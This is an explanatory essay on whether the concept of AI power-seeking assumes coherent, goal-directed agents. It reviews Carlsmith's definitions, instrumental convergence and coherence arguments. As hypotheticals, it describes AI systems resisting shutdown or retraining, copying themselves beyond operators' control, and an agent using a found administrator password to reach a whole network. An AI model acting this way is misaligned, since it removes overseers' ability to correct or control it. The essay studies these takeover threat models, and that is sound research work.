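# Does Defining AI Power-Seeking Presuppose Coherent, Goal-Directed Agents?

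## What is power-seeking, and what is the objection to defining it?

In the study of AI risk, power-seeking means an AI system gaining or keeping power, especially power its designers did not intend it to have. For example, a system might copy itself to a server outside its operators' control, or talk a user out of shutting it down. Many arguments that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity depend on this concept. People seek things because they want them, usually for longer than a moment. The conceptual objection is that if an AI system has no lasting wants, or has several that conflict, it is unclear what it would mean for that system to seek anything.

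Power here means whatever helps a wide range of agents achieve a wide range of objectives in a given environment. This wording is close to that of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report that later writers often take as their starting point. Examples of power include money, computing resources, passwords, legal authority and influence over people. What counts depends on the environment; a rook, for example, is very useful in a chess game but almost useless elsewhere. Some researchers have also tried to measure power mathematically.

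A goal, or objective, is an outcome or criterion that a system uses to select its actions. A navigation app that picks the route with the shortest travel time has a goal in this thin sense, which doesn't require feelings. Being an agent requires more than having such a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

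People can easily confuse a system's own goal with what its developers hoped for, or with the reward signal, the score that a training process uses to adjust the system. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a program meant to win a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect them indefinitely. The objection concerns the system's own goals, and neither the designers' intention nor the reward settles whether this program had any.

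### Why arguments about catastrophe rely on power-seeking

Carlsmith's report argues in six steps. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power on a damaging scale. Fifth, together they will disempower nearly all of humanity. Sixth, this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six steps hold at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

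This argument focuses on power-seeking rather than other technological failures because a power-seeking system would work against the people who want to stop it, and the power it started with would no longer limit the harm it could do. Carlsmith imagines, by contrast, an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not try to get more computers or stop engineers from taking it off the grid, so the engineers can notice the fault and correct it. Similarly, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the clean-up.

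That contrast depends on the word "trying", which implies a goal. But an observer could recognise much of the behaviour that worries Carlsmith without deciding whether the system is trying to do anything. His list includes breaking out of a contained environment, acquiring extra computing resources, making backup copies and resisting retraining. An engineer can spot an unauthorised copy in the server logs without any view on what the system's goal was. Other items on the list are less neutral. A system can hardly mislead people about its goals, for example, unless it has some.

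### Instrumental convergence

Few developers would ask an AI system to seize power. The usual argument that one might do so anyway starts by distinguishing final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and who buys new trainers as an instrumental goal. Trainers help few people besides runners, whereas money would also help a novelist or a smuggler. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that power, like money, is useful for most goals, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it.

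Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the example of a chess robot. The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, so it should try to keep anyone from turning it off.

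The standard formulation, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Tarsney points out that Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers make little explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers grouped these values under "power" because each adds to what an agent can do.

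Bostrom had already objected to the word "drive" because it suggested to him a felt urge of the kind that willpower sometimes resists. He observed that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so serves almost everyone's goals. He wanted a term for what an agent has reason to do that didn't imply anything about its psychology. But saying that an agent has reason to do something still presupposes an agent with goals.

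In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's formulation conflates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. That example concerns an agent with several goals, but Thorstad also mentions a more basic difficulty, which he sets aside. Many arguments that move from "would help" to "will pursue" assume that AI systems are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them. Bales and colleagues likewise note that instrumental convergence relies on AI systems having goals of some kind, and say that this assumption may deserve further scrutiny.

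### The objection as an argument

So far the difficulty concerns a prediction. A critic can also turn it against the term "power-seeking" itself, as follows:

1. To seek something is to have it as a goal, or as a means to a goal.
2. A goal that explains what a system does over time must be stable over that time, and must belong to one system instead of being scattered among parts that work against each other.
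3. Some AI systems have no goals like that.
4. Therefore, when someone calls such a system power-seeking, either the term does not apply, or it smuggles in the premise that the system is a coherent agent.

Whether "seeking" implies a goal depends partly on how people use the word, and usage varies. Engineers talk about heat-seeking missiles and gardeners talk about roots that seek water, but neither group means to make a claim about minds.

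The demand for stability and unity comes from the purpose of explaining behaviour by goals, which is to connect separate acts and help predict later ones. Suppose an AI system obtains a password on Monday and a second server on Tuesday. If both acts serve one aim, naming that aim explains them together and helps an observer predict what the system will do on Wednesday. If Monday's act followed from a clumsy instruction and Tuesday's from an unrelated quirk of training, saying that the system "was seeking power" asserts a connection that does not exist. Carlsmith himself accepts a related condition for the most worrying cases. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) lists "adequate execution coherence" among the prerequisites, meaning that the system's later behaviour must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose, without dropping it for some other priority. How long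 the goal has to last depends on the act, since stealing a password takes less time than taking over a company.

The claim that an AI system lacks stable, unified goals is empirical, and it could be true of one system but false of its successor.

The objection leads to a dilemma. If the term "power-seeking" does not apply to incoherent systems, then arguments about power-seeking cover fewer systems than they appear to. They exclude a system that accumulates servers sporadically, however much damage it does. If people apply the term to incoherent systems anyway, they risk arguing in a circle, because they infer that the system will keep pursuing power from a label that already includes persistent pursuit in its meaning. The objection concerns what one may infer from the label and does not imply that incoherent systems are safe.

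### Where the assumption could enter

An assumption about goals could come from the meaning of the word "seek", the wording of a particular definition, or the inference that predicts power-seeking. The assumption could be present in one of these and absent from another, so a reply that works for one may not work for another.

In its most demanding ordinary sense, to seek something is to try to get it. In the 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. Gaining power is not enough to count as seeking it in this sense. Bales and colleagues mention that militaries might hand control of drones to AI systems. Such a system would have gained a good deal of power, but few people would say on that ground alone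 that it had sought any.

A definition can give "power-seeking" a weaker meaning, but its wording may still assume goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources "that help achieve goals", whatever those goals may be, and adds that an AI system need not want power in a human sense. This definition doesn't require human-like desire, but it leaves open whose goals the resources help to achieve and whether a system without goals could meet it. Carlsmith's definition explicitly refers to the system's objectives.

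A researcher could define power-seeking purely by what systems do, then predict it on the ground that power would serve their goals. The prediction would still assume that the systems are goal-directed, even though the definition doesn't. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains that this inference can fail because a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. No process inside the machine searches for ways to make the house tidier, so there is no reason to expect it to discover strange new ones, such as earning money to hire a cleaner.

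### Three strengths of agency

The phrase "coherent, goal-directed agent" covers requirements of very different strength.

The weakest is planning within one task. The system uses a model of its surroundings to choose steps that lead to a result, and continues until the task ends. This doesn't imply anything about what it will do in the next task, or whether it will do anything after it finishes.

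A more demanding requirement is that goals be stable across contexts, so that the same goal governs behaviour even when the user, the task or the phrasing of a request changes. An assistant that guards one client's budget and squanders another's may plan carefully both times, but its behaviour gives no evidence of a stable goal about money.

The strongest requirement is that the system maximise one consistent set of preferences, so that all its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. In Grace's example of inconsistent preferences, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences form a loop, so no set of scores for the four fruits can match them. The usual formal model of a consistent agent is the expected-utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number and picks the option with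 the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Tarsney assumes such an agent in his own proofs and acknowledges that the assumption is substantive. According to Grace, no physical system fully meets this requirement, because exact maximisation takes more computation than anything could perform, and humans too are at best approximations.

These may not be points on a single scale. Grace suggests, for instance, that how consistently a system evaluates its options differs from how strongly it tends to make itself more consistent, and that calling both "more agentic" hides the difference. Carlsmith warns, about his own argument, that a reasoner can rely on a weaker concept of agency at one point and a stronger one at another. For example, someone might show that companies will want AI systems that plan well within tasks, and then predict behaviour that only a consistent maximiser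 would display.

### Four test cases

Definitions of power-seeking are easier to compare on particular cases, and four will do most of the work.

A forest fire burns fuel, jumps gaps, and becomes harder to put out as it grows. According to Carlsmith, Grace often uses fires as an example because they satisfy many proposed definitions of agency, since a fire brings about a certain type of outcome fairly robustly.

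A computer virus copies itself from machine to machine, and some viruses also disable antivirus software. Access to machines is power in the sense given above. The person who wrote the virus's instructions presumably had goals, but whatever that person intended, the versions that survive are the ones that spread quickly or escape detection.

A chess engine uses a model of the game to search through possible moves and choose among them. It may win material and take control of the centre, which are useful for almost any plan on the board. Its model contains no off-switch, electricity supply or opponent outside the game, so it differs from Omohundro's chess robot, which takes into account that someone could turn it off.

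The last case is a language-model agent. As Tarsney describes it, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as feedback arrives. A company might ask such an agent to fix a bug in one program, which requires access to only one folder. Sometimes the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to gain access to the whole network. Other times, with a different user or slightly different instructions, it makes the same repair without leaving the folder. It plans competently each time. One observer might conclude that the agent has a goal of gaining access that only some contexts bring out, another that it has a different goal in each context, and a third that it picked up a habit in training and has no goal concerning access.

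## What does Carlsmith's definition require of an AI system?

Carlsmith's 2021 report defines *misaligned* power-seeking rather than power-seeking in general. He uses the term for active efforts by an AI system to get or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, where those efforts arise from problems with the system's objectives. This definition assumes goals of some kind, because an active effort aims at a result, and the definition also requires that the effort arise from a fault in what the system is pursuing. Whether it assumes a coherent agent depends on what Carlsmith counts as having an objective.

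### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. "Advanced" means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. This condition is about ability and doesn't mention goals.

Carlsmith's planning condition requires a system to engage in agentic planning, which means making plans and carrying them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. A person does this when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, or when working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The person uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria, and those criteria are the objectives. Carlsmith stresses planning because people use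 "trying" so loosely that they might say a microwave is trying to warm their food, though they would hardly say it is planning to.

A system has strategic awareness if it makes plans using models that are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

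These conditions sort most of the test cases from the previous section. A forest fire is not a planner, because it has no model of the world. Carlsmith says that computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, but that they too lack the relevant kind of agency. Game-playing programs do count as planners. One of his examples is MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan its moves. But he says that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the board. An ordinary chess engine lacks it for the same reason.

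Language models were harder to classify. Carlsmith thought that a system like GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, might do something like planning when it produced text, but that its output alone would not necessarily show this. Even a system that wrote an excellent business plan on request would meet the definition only if it produced the plan as a way of promoting its own objectives.

### How close to a planner is close enough?

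People dispute whether even humans really choose actions by modelling outcomes and scoring them. Carlsmith replies that humans do something close enough to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, as if they did. He applies the same standard to AI systems, without requiring any particular algorithm or form of internal representation. If treating a system as a planner yields the right predictions, those predictions hold whether the system really plans or only does something similar. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

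The standard can be applied to Grace's imagined machine, which keeps a house tidy through a huge number of reflexes, by checking which predictions succeed. Carlsmith points out that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, so a system made of "if-then" rules may or may not plan. The same nervous system can pull a hand away from a hot stove by reflex and arrange a trip. An observer who treats Grace's machine as a planner will correctly predict that it picks up a sock in the hallway, but may wrongly predict that it will earn money to hire a cleaner. In that case, the machine is close enough to a planner for the first prediction but not for the second, and arguments about power-seeking need predictions of the second kind.

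### What Carlsmith does not assume

Carlsmith gives a long list of things that agentic planning does not require:

- The system need not contain an explicit objective function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes, and describing it as an expected-utility maximiser need not be helpful.
- It need not plan in all circumstances. It might plan only after someone gives it a task, and have no objectives the rest of the time.
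- Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances, and they need not reduce to a set of things it values for their own sake.
- It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans on its own.
- It need not be able to modify itself or go on learning, and it may be able to do no more than answer questions.
- Observers may find it hard to tell whether the system is planning at all.

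Under the first and third items, a system doesn't need either of the two more demanding kinds of agency from the previous section, which were maximising one consistent set of preferences and having goals that stay the same across contexts. The assistant that carefully guards one client's budget and squanders another's just as carefully could count as an agentic planner in both cases. The fourth item also loosens the requirement that the system be unified, since a collection of simple components can qualify if the whole behaves enough like a planner.

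Carlsmith's way of defining safety also leaves room for systems that behave differently in different contexts. He calls a system "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking, if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will actually receive, and "fully PS-aligned" if it does not do so on any physically possible input. Neither definition requires a motive that persists from one input to the next. A system that engages in misaligned power-seeking on a single possible input is not fully PS-aligned, whatever it does on other inputs, but it may still be practically PS-aligned if operators can keep that input away from it.

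### Where the definitions mention objectives

| Term | What it requires | Whose objectives it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Usefulness to many kinds of agents for many purposes | Those of agents in general |
| Agentic planning | Making plans and carrying them out, using models of the world | The system's own |
| Strategic awareness | Models that represent what gaining or keeping power would lead to | None directly, but only an agentic planner can have it |
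| Misaligned behaviour | Unintended behaviour that arises from problems with objectives | The system's own |
| Misaligned power-seeking | Active, unintended efforts to get or keep power that arise from such problems | The system's own |
| Practical PS-alignment | No misaligned power-seeking on the inputs the system will receive | The system's own, by way of the previous definition |

Misaligned behaviour is the hardest of these to apply. If a designer builds a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise, Carlsmith calls this behaviour unintended but not misaligned, because the system pursued the right objective and made a mistake. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

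Even the stock market case is hard to classify. Because the system had a false belief about the share price, its designer would have been better off if the system had been trying to *lose* money. In that sense, it was trying to do something its designer didn't want. Carlsmith thinks that calling its behaviour aligned probably depends on a common-sense reading of its objectives and abilities together. He admits he has no rigorous way to attribute unintended behaviour to a system's objectives rather than to some other fault, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. If necessary, he says, one could stop talking about alignment and discuss unintended behaviour, "perhaps of a suitably agentic kind", or just catastrophic behaviour from any source.

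Other writers' definitions have the same difficulty. Among those Thorstad collects, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales's definition counts goals as misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and Leonard Dung's allows for goals, values or an objective function. Carlsmith at least starts from unintended behaviour, which is observable, and brings in objectives only to explain it.

Whether an AI system's behaviour counts as misaligned power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition depends on why the system did it. For example, a language-model agent assigned a repair might use an administrator's password to get wider access to a network. If it misread its instructions and believed the repair covered the whole network, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned. If it wanted the access for a purpose its designers would reject, it was engaged in misaligned power-seeking, though the server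 logs might look the same in both cases.

### The electrical grid, step by step

The power-grid system from the previous section supplies only one town. Under Carlsmith's definitions, this is misaligned behaviour because it comes from a problem with the system's objectives, but it is not power-seeking.

Carlsmith describes two behaviors that would make the system power-seeking. It might hack into more computing resources to work out better ways of getting electricity to town A, which would be an effort to gain power. Or it might resist people's attempts to remove its influence over the grid, which would be an effort to keep power. Gaining power without any effort, for example because a clerical error gave the system a second server, would not be enough.

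Carlsmith then imagines a more sophisticated version that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A. Its models are good enough to show that gaining power would help, but it never considers plans that involve doing so. This system would be an agentic planner with strategic awareness and faulty objectives, but it would not be a power-seeker. Carlsmith accepts that such a system is possible, so he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what to expect by default, not as something that follows from the meaning of "agentic planning".

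He suspects, though, that such a system would be hard to build, because its planning would have to keep skipping an option that it was well placed to notice and that would serve its objectives. He discusses a comparison with people, who rarely consider murder. In most situations murder would not serve their aims, so they lose little by never thinking about it, whereas the grid system would be passing up something useful. Designers might do better with a system that considers such plans but rates them very low by its criteria, although Carlsmith thinks this may be about as hard as giving it good objectives.

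### Where Carlsmith thinks his concepts may mislead

Carlsmith twice names this part of his argument as one of his "top candidates" for where it might mislead. His first concern is muddy abstractions about planning and agency, and his second is a specific prediction. The prediction is that we should, by default, expect a system to seek power in a given circumstance if it would be planning there in pursuit of problematic objectives, power would promote those objectives, and its models put it in a position to recognise this.

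Carlsmith says he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions, so that a system counts as a strategically aware planner only if they hold for it. This makes the prediction safer, but anyone who applies the argument to a particular system must first show that such predictions hold for that system. Evidence that the system plans well while fixing software would not be enough. Treating it as enough would be the switch from a weaker to a stronger concept of agency that Carlsmith warns against. The objection about coherence has more force against the claim that a particular system meets his definitions than against their wording.

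Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument in a footnote that doesn't mention goals, but he thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on expecting something like agentic planning to develop. Elsewhere, he suggests that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking".

### The prerequisites from 2025

In 2025 Carlsmith returned to the subject with a list of prerequisites for what he calls rogue behaviour, which means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways. Four of them concern agency:

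- *Agentic planning:* the system can search over plans, choose among them by some criteria, and carry them out.
- *Planning-driven behaviour:* planning actually produces what the system does in the case at hand.
- *Adequate execution coherence:* the system's later behaviour is consistent enough that it carries out the plan it chose.
- *Consideration of rogue options:* the plans it considers include at least one that involves going rogue.

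The second condition distinguishes being able to plan from acting on a plan. A language model may write a decent business plan, but according to Carlsmith it isn't choosing its words by comparing the predicted effects of the alternatives. Humans can also make plans, but they don't always act on them. So evidence that a system can plan does not show that a particular act, such as copying a password, came from a plan.

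Of Carlsmith's conditions, adequate execution coherence comes closest to the unity that critics have in mind. His example of failure is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. The condition is much weaker than requiring choices to fit one consistent set of preferences. Someone who ranks exercise inconsistently against sleep, work and television can still satisfy it by going to the gym as planned. The 2021 report allowed objectives to vary with circumstances, and this condition still does, provided they don't change so much during a plan that the plan fails.

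Two further prerequisites concern motivation. The first, "consequentialism", requires that the system be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, though Carlsmith says it need only care about them a little. The second is an adequate time horizon, which means the system must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to acquire power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers. Even when all six prerequisites hold, going rogue must also look better to the system overall than its best alternative. Carlsmith's framework for comparing these options assumes that the system thinks about how likely different outcomes are and gives the likelier ones more weight, but it does not assume a consistent utility function or strict expected-value reasoning.

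These are conditions for the standard case, not a new definition. Carlsmith sets aside AI systems that come to value power for its own sake, because predicting that would take a different argument about which motives training instils. He thinks AI agents already met four of the six conditions in 2025, at least in weak forms, but he found the other two, consideration of rogue options and an adequate time horizon, harder to judge. He expects developers to strengthen most of the six properties deliberately, because an assistant needs them to complete a week-long coding project or run a company.

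### Ngo's goal-directed agency

Carlsmith says his report is probably most similar, among earlier analyses, to one the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020. Ngo used "goal-directed agency" to mean what connects instrumental convergence to dangerous behaviour. Such an agent has final goals on a large enough scale to benefit from power, and pursues power even when this leads to extreme outcomes.

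Ngo broke this agency into six traits. The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it. It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones. It judges plans by their outcomes. It takes account of effects that are distant in space or time. It is internally unified behind the plan it judges best. It adapts its plans as circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees, so a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

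Most of these traits have counterparts in Carlsmith's two lists, but Ngo put more weight on internal unity. Carlsmith asks whether the system carries out its plan, while Ngo also counted conflict between parts of a system against its agency. He noted that humans fall short when their impulses conflict with their considered aims, or when their goals change a lot over time. But he did not require a system to score high on every trait to pursue power. An AI system that wanted power as a final goal might pursue it while lacking many of the traits. He also pointed out that humanity came to dominate the world without a unified plan, because many individuals tried to expand their own influence in the short term.

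### How the objection fares

Carlsmith's definition fits the objection's first premise, that seeking something involves having a goal. He only partly accepts the second, that the goal must be stable and unified. In the standard case, the system must stick to a plan until it is complete, and its parts must not make the plan fail. He does not require the same goal to govern its behaviour with other users or on other tasks, or its choices to fit a single ranking of outcomes. He explicitly disclaims the assumption that the system is a maximiser or has one constant goal, so critics who say his definition presupposes either are misreading it.

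The critic is right that the definition requires some goal-directed planning. Carlsmith states this condition openly and treats whether anyone will build systems that meet it as a separate question, so the definition isn't circular. But the condition means the argument doesn't cover an AI system that accumulates servers through habit or accident rather than planning.

Much therefore depends on how likely AI systems are to plan. Tarsney considers it far from obvious that every sufficiently capable AI system must have goals and beliefs and act on them, though he thinks people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, because planning is so general and useful, any system that deserves to be called artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to plan, and should therefore recognise the value of seeking power.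 Part of that conclusion follows from the paper's definition of AGI, which, as is common, includes planning.

The argument also does not show that a system meets Carlsmith's 2025 conditions, because a system that *can* plan need not behave in a planning-driven way. Carlsmith thinks developers could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of AI systems whose behaviour is not coherent and planning-driven.

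## Does being capable make a system coherent?

Carlsmith's definition does not require an AI system to have one consistent set of preferences. But if systems tended to acquire one as they became more capable, the objection about incoherent systems would apply mainly to weak systems, which worry people less. Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, developed what is usually called the coherence argument for expecting more capable systems to have consistent preferences.

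Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument that coherence leads to goal-directedness. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that are worse by its own standards. Advanced AI systems will tend to avoid such choices, because both they and their makers will try to improve how they choose, and competition will favour systems that choose well. They will therefore come close to maximising expected utility, stopping where further consistency isn't worth the effort. Maximising expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal, so advanced AI systems will be goal-directed. Grace does not endorse this version of the argument, and critics have disputed nearly every step.

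### The money pump

The first step relies on examples called money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with C and 30 units. A trader offers it B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit, and finally C for A and one unit. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the one it has. It now has C again, but only 27 units. After ten rounds of these trades, it has C and no money.

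Like Grace's loop of fruit preferences, these preferences fit no set of scores.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences such scores can represent when the options include gambles. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness:* given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
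- *Continuity:* if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- *Independence:* if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when each comes as one prize in a gamble, provided the odds and the other prize are the same.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when someone can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose A has utility 10, B has 6 and C has 0. A gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C has an average utility of 7, so the agent prefers it to getting B for certain. If the chances are 50% each, the average is 5 and the agent prefers B. The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic, as long as it chooses as if it did.

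The theorem does not show that AI systems will satisfy the axioms. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, asks whether they will and points to selection and reinforcement learning as possible reasons. The reward signal in reinforcement learning gives the training process an explicit objective, but it does not necessarily give the trained system one.

### Any behaviour maximises something

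In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the last step fails, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Utilities can attach to whole histories, meaning everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. For any system, one can write a utility function that gives one point whenever the system does what it would in fact do after that history, and zero points for anything else. The system then gets the highest possible score at every step. (If a run can end early, the function should also give no further points after a deviation, so that the system can't gain by deviating once to keep the run going.)

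Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, because a random number generator controls its motors. Under the utility function just described, the robot is a perfect maximiser, because it makes exactly the twitches that the function scores highest. If it breaks down, that also counts as the best possible outcome. But nobody would conclude from this that the robot will try to acquire spare parts or prevent people from turning it off.

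We can defend the agent in the money pump the same way. Perhaps it wanted to have B for a while, then A, and then C again. As Grace points out, an airline has not tricked a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

This is why coherence alone predicts nothing. The twitching robot maximises a utility function, and so does a system that copies itself to every server it can reach, so we can't tell which of these a system will do from knowing only that it maximises *some* utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but contends that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, judged Shah broadly correct but later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used.

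Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI systems, but that this conclusion needs a premise about what the systems care about. If an agent cares only about which items and how much money it ends up with, a series of trades that leaves it with the same item and less money is a loss.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that training gives us reason to accept this premise. If developers score a system by its results, strategies that go in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove them. This argument is reasonable and applies to many present systems, but it depends on facts about training that aren't part of the theorem. It also covers only waste that lowers the score.

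### Incomplete preferences

Philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first step. Writers on AI risk had often claimed that certain theorems show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Some of the others constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

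Money pump arguments might fill the gap, but Thornley thinks they fail to establish completeness. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make it prefer that pot. But the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar.

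A trader might try to exploit this agent by offering the album for the egg, and then offering the egg back for the album and a dollar. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but after both it has the egg and one dollar less. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. The agent gave up the egg in the first trade, so it refuses to buy it back for a dollar and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, and it still has no single ranking of eggs and albums.

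Thornley's proof that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face. Critics object that real agents seldom know this. Thornley replies that any loss would then be due to the agent's ignorance and need not show that its preferences are defective. This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but a weaker reason to expect incomplete preferences to survive training, because training that penalises losses may do so whatever their cause.

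Shah replied that a simple coherence theorem does exist. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and nobody can run a money pump on it, its preferences must be transitive. Thornley accepted the proof but said it does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, since the agent must have a price for every swap. So their disagreement is partly about what to call a coherence theorem. Both think the theorems alone do not show that a capable system will have goals.

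Incomplete preferences also complicate measurement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a fully rational agent to choose between options it cannot compare can make it look less than rational. Incomparability may therefore explain some apparent inconsistency in AI systems, although *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found patterns in language models' choices that a single ranking with random noise could not explain.

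### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) examines the coherence argument as a prediction about artificial general intelligence. Bales finds no money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model how a system behaves, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

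Even if violating any of the axioms exposed a system to a money pump, capable systems might not protect themselves. Bales gives the example of a company board that chooses among three plans by majority vote. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board therefore prefers X to Y (by Alice and Bob's votes), Y to Z (Bob and Carol's), and Z to X (Alice and Carol's). Its preferences form a loop even though each member's are consistent. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, presumably because few people can exploit the loop or because voting has other benefits.

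To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, someone would need to know about them and be able to offer the right trades. Consistency does little to protect an agent against ordinary exploitation, such as when fraudsters give people false information or investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than others do. Developers might gain more by improving a system's financial reasoning than by removing every inconsistency in its preferences. Removing them also takes computation.

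A system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to leave an inconsistency in its preferences alone. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and makes its successor's preferences consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, although the original system considers A worse than C.

The board example shows only that successful organisations can tolerate *some* inconsistency. A company that moved its headquarters back and forth every week would not last long. Bales accepts that capable systems may come closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. But given Shah's point, this helps predict a system's behaviour only if one knows something about its utility function. Developers can't yet infer that function from how they trained the system, and *Math for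 AI safety* suggests that a theory that let them do so would be an important advance.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees with Shah's observation but thinks people infer too much from it. Consistency can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Whether a system is consistent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

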